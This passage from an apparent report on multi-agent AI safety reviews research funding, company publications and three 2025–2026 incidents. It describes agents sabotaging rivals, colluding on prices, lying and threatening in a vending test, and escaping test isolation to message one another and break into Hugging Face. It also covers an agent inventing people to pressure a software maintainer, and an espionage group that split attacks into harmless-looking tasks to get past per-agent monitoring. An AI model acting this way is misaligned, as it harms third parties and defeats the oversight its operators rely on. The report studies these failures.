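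The Foundation had too little money or too few places for all the strong PhD students who applied. It received 150 applications for its first fellowships and initially judged about 45 of them (30%) to be relevant and high-quality. It offered 16 places, only eight of them fully funded. The next round had 240 applications and 14 fellows, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026).

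The Cooperative AI Foundation has since reduced its support for students. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, which is open until 20 December 2026, no longer pays tuition or living stipends. Fellows get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, along with small equipment grants and travel to the Foundation's events. They can apply to extend the fellowship each year.

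If the Foundation again chooses 14 fellows, the two main allowances will cost it about $106,000 a year, compared with the roughly $360,000 it recorded in fellowship expenses in 2024. The new terms may still help students who already have a salary, particularly those who need computing power for experiments with many agents. They do much less for someone who cannot start a PhD without a stipend, and the 2024 applications suggest that the field was turning away good candidates even when the Foundation offered stipends.

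## What AI companies study, and what incidents show

Grant records leave out the research that AI companies pay for themselves. These companies have the newest models and logs of what their agents do, so they can study failures that outsiders never see. In September 2024, a review of their published safety research found nothing on multi-agent safety. Two years later, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published on the subject, and OpenAI has had to investigate a multi-agent failure of its own.

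### A count of zero

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It assigns each paper to the best-fitting of 11 categories. Improving human feedback had 31 papers and interpretability had 19, while multi-agent safety and control had none.

Delaney and colleagues' search could easily miss relevant work. They looked through the companies' websites, then searched a preprint server for papers that had certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. Melting Pot 2.0, DeepMind's test suite for agents interacting with strangers, had none of those terms in its title. The search missed other papers because the first author worked elsewhere or because DeepMind's website did not link to them. Delaney and colleagues explain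 this in a footnote and say that their count of zero understates what the companies were doing. They add that DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and that senior people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the Cooperative AI Foundation's board.

Four of the missing papers they name are from the review period. Adding them would give multi-agent safety 4 papers out of 84, more than honesty or power-seeking, which had 3 each. Looser rules would probably add papers to other categories too, so multi-agent safety's rank might not change much.

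Finding no multi-agent safety papers among the 80 is also less surprising than it looks. Multi-agent safety made up 1.9% of safety papers in the conference count. At the same share, a set of 80 company papers would contain 1.5 on average, and none about one time in five. The review therefore rules out a large programme of published, safety-labelled work at these companies, but it can't show that they neglected the subject more than other researchers did.

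### Who gets the blame

Because companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also asked whether reputation, regulation or the usefulness of the product would motivate a company to study each category.

Suppose a shopping agent from one company and a sales agent from another keep answering each other's offers until a customer has bought 400 chairs. Each company can blame the other's agent, so its reputation suffers less than if its own product had clearly failed. A regulator would struggle to write a rule on who must prevent the next case. Reputation and regulation therefore give companies less reason to prevent such failures than to prevent faults in a single system. Testing a solution might also require the two companies to cooperate, which could raise concerns under competition law, although the law often allows cooperation on standards.

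Usefulness pushes the other way, because customers want agents that can deal with other agents.

The argument about blame depends on who built the agents, not on how many principals they have. If both agents in the chair example ran on Claude, journalists and regulators would know which developer to call, even though the customer and the shop had different interests. When one company builds and runs all the agents, reputational and regulatory pressure should be about as strong as for any other product. If the argument is right, neglect should occur mainly where agents from different developers interact.

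Delaney and colleagues tentatively forecast that progress on multi-agent safety might be slow without money or effort from governments, charities or academics. They expected the subject to become more relevant as companies built more autonomous agents, but thought the difficulty of assigning blame might remain.

### Company research since the review

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind discuss markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify these markets by whether they were designed or emerged on their own, and by how easily trouble can spread between them and the human economy. They expect that, by default, a large agent economy will emerge unplanned, with few barriers between it and the human economy, so a sudden crash among the agents could cost people money. No single company can put up these barriers, so building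 them is a collective action problem. They also worry about inequality, because early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users.

Three months later, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) raised the possibility that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task that people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents that individually lack this ability. In one example, one agent finds a company's filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyses the trend and a fourth assembles a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The paper proposes four layers of defence: rules for the market in which agents trade, safety measures for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation.

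*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) addresses blame more directly. It proposes a framework for handing tasks between agents, or between agents and people, that also settles who has authority and who is accountable.

These papers are weaker evidence of a change across the company than their number suggests. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero co-wrote all three, and each paper proposes a framework rather than reporting an experiment. A small group with a strong interest in the subject could have produced them all. Google DeepMind's contribution to the 2026 fund is better evidence that its managers take the subject seriously.

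Anthropic has done more experiments. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reported a series of tests in which its models failed as groups:

- Three copies of a model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents soon began to sabotage one another, for example by disabling accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended.
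- Between three and eight agents set prices in a simulated market. They kept prices high even without a private channel, by matching one another's prices on a public list.
- Groups of four had to choose between two options, and each agent held some of the facts. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

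Mythos 5 did best in the first and third tests, which somewhat supports the hope that better models will cooperate better. But Anthropic found that agents running on its Mythos models often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce, and concluded that coordination doesn't naturally follow from greater intelligence or from the alignment of each model. The studies by Srinivasan and colleagues and by Paliskara and colleagues also came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, so the company's interest goes beyond one team.

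OpenAI's published work on the subject mostly responds to its own incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced new training to make models distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. The company had already been training agents to work together, but more to improve their abilities than to make them safer.

Pre-release testing has changed least. Companies usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. Anderson wrote in late August 2026 that system cards contained only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation: a set of basic ability tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Google DeepMind's complaint about isolated testing therefore still applied to the leading companies' system cards.

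In the vending test, Claude lied, threatened rivals, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels. A test of one agent with no competitors could not have shown the cartels. Anthropic had trained Claude for business tasks and to resist hostile agents, and according to Anderson, the misconduct disappeared once Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

The forecast of slow progress was too pessimistic about research at two of the three companies, and roughly right about tests before release. The research grew as companies began to sell teams of agents. This fits with sales giving companies a reason to do the research, whereas Delaney and colleagues expected that incentive to work against it. The growth extends beyond one company, but the evidence doesn't show a change across the industry, because the 2024 review did not cover Meta, Microsoft or the Chinese developers and so provides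 no baseline for them.

A repeat of the 2024 count might miss most of this growth. Of the three Google DeepMind papers, only *Distributional AGI Safety* has "safety" in its title, so the search might find the other two only if the company's website linked to them. The count would also exclude Anthropic's experiments, because Anthropic published them as a web page and the review counted only papers.

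Counts of company papers may also be getting less reliable. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, up to March 2025. It found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, and it found signs that both companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind, which may have held papers back for competitive reasons. If so, paper counts could miss years of a company's research on interacting agents.

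### Three incidents

Incidents can reveal problems that were not public. Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, cited three as evidence that multi-agent safety needs more attention, and argued that researchers had anticipated them in published work. The table summarises how well each incident fits that argument.

| Incident | Who ran the agents | Did interaction cause the harm? | Had published research warned of it? |
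|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | To a large extent | Yes, in general terms |
| British government tests, July 2026 | The AI Security Institute | Only to a small extent | Partly |
| GTG-1002 spying campaign, September 2025 | A hacking group | Partly | Yes, including the method |

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but many found a way to leave messages for one another. A large group then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were stuck on tasks that no model had ever solved, and they were looking for ways to cheat.

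OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, though it could remove confidential information from their report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators judged that the group had reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. One reason was that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

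Interaction also weakened the agents' judgement. One agent stopped because it thought the next step was unauthorised, then continued when another agent, which had no authority over it, wrote that it could go ahead. Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in.

But interaction was only one of the causes. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already trying to cheat, so those that met there were not a typical sample. Some agents that found it refused to take part. OpenAI had also run the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have. It later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could make attempts to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. To measure how much the message board added, researchers would need to run the same tasks with the same safeguards but no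 way for the agents to communicate.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests that the board may not have made every task easier. Forty-five cooperating agents and a set of agents working separately looked for flaws in software. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, they found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of computing. A real attack probably gains more from teamwork, because its steps depend on one another and one agent's discovery can let the others proceed.

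The agents all acted for OpenAI alone, but it had not set them up as a team. OpenAI believes their habit of contacting one another came from training in which other agents were allowed to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues lacked a case study when they warned that groups of agents might acquire new goals or abilities, and this incident provides one. However, their warning was much less specific than OpenAI's explanation. A developer who read it in 2025 would not have learned that training agents to cooperate could lead isolated agents to seek each other out.

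In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. It gave the models internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

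Anderson describes this as agents coordinating while they put pressure on the maintainer. AISI attributes less of it to coordination and says most of the activity came from one agent that persisted for a long time. That agent also left public messages offering to work with others, and some later agents used accounts it had left behind. A single agent invented all the fake people, so the worst behaviour could have happened without other agents.

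AISI was the only principal in this case too. Anderson says that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had warned of several agents using social engineering, or attempts to manipulate people. This case fits that warning only in part, because one agent was pretending to be several people.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its system divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually and gave them to Claude sub-agents. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

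The attackers intended the harm, and the agents made it easier to cause and harder to detect. Dividing the work helped to hide its purpose, but the group also claimed to be testing defences for a security firm, and Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude's help. Interaction between agents was useful to the attackers but not strictly necessary, because a patient attacker could also split up a task by hand and give the parts to one model in separate conversations.

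The agents again worked for one principal and did largely what it intended. By Anderson's account, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had described attacks that split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. Their paper, which appeared four months before Anthropic detected the campaign, was the most accurate of the warnings.

One organisation ran all the agents in each of these cases, so none is an example of the multi-principal failures that the 2026 fund prioritises. The Hugging Face incident gives some support to the funders' reason for leaving other problems to the market. Responsibility was clear, and OpenAI paused some training, strengthened its monitoring and began the new alignment training within weeks. But market pressure did not prevent the attack, and Hugging Face suffered some of the damage.

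### From incidents to the size of the problem

These incidents show that some failures can happen outside a designed experiment, which matters because the subject's supporters conceded in early 2025 that most of the dynamics had not yet emerged. Agents or their operators got into real companies' systems in two of the three cases, but none of the incidents came close in severity to the deaths or the billions of dollars that experts considered in the surveys.

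The incidents show much less about how often such behavior occurs. In the British tests, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) included an action outside the limits of the test. But AISI had chosen unusually permissive conditions, and only some of those actions involved other agents. People outside the companies can't calculate a rate for agents in ordinary use because they don't know how many interact each day.

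By August 2026, the evaluator METR had documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, such as escaping from a test, inventing results or doing something the user did not want, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anderson picked three prominent cases to make a point about groups. These can't be used to say that 3 in 44 incidents are multi-agent, because GTG-1002's agents did what their users wanted and may not belong on METR's list. To find the real share, someone would have to go through all 44 cases and record whether another agent made a difference.

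Some multi-agent harms are much easier to notice than others. OpenAI and AISI both had security staff who could spot suspicious activity on their own systems. If pricing agents from four shops keep prices 10% too high, they may not set off an alarm, and no single log may show the problem. The absence of a well-known multi-principal incident is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare. It may also reflect how few of these systems people have deployed.

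Incidents are even weaker evidence of how much research exists. Computer security has an enormous literature, and break-ins still happen every day. An incident may occur because nobody knows how to prevent it, or because the people in charge did not use what they knew. The second reason partly explains the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of its monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

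GTG-1002 may be closer to the first kind. Anderson cites research showing that monitoring each agent separately fails when an attacker spreads a harmful task across many agents, and believes that all current monitoring checks agents separately. Better monitoring would need new methods for recognising a harmful plan from its separate parts. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had described the attack before Anthropic found it in use, but building a defence against an attack takes much more work than describing it.
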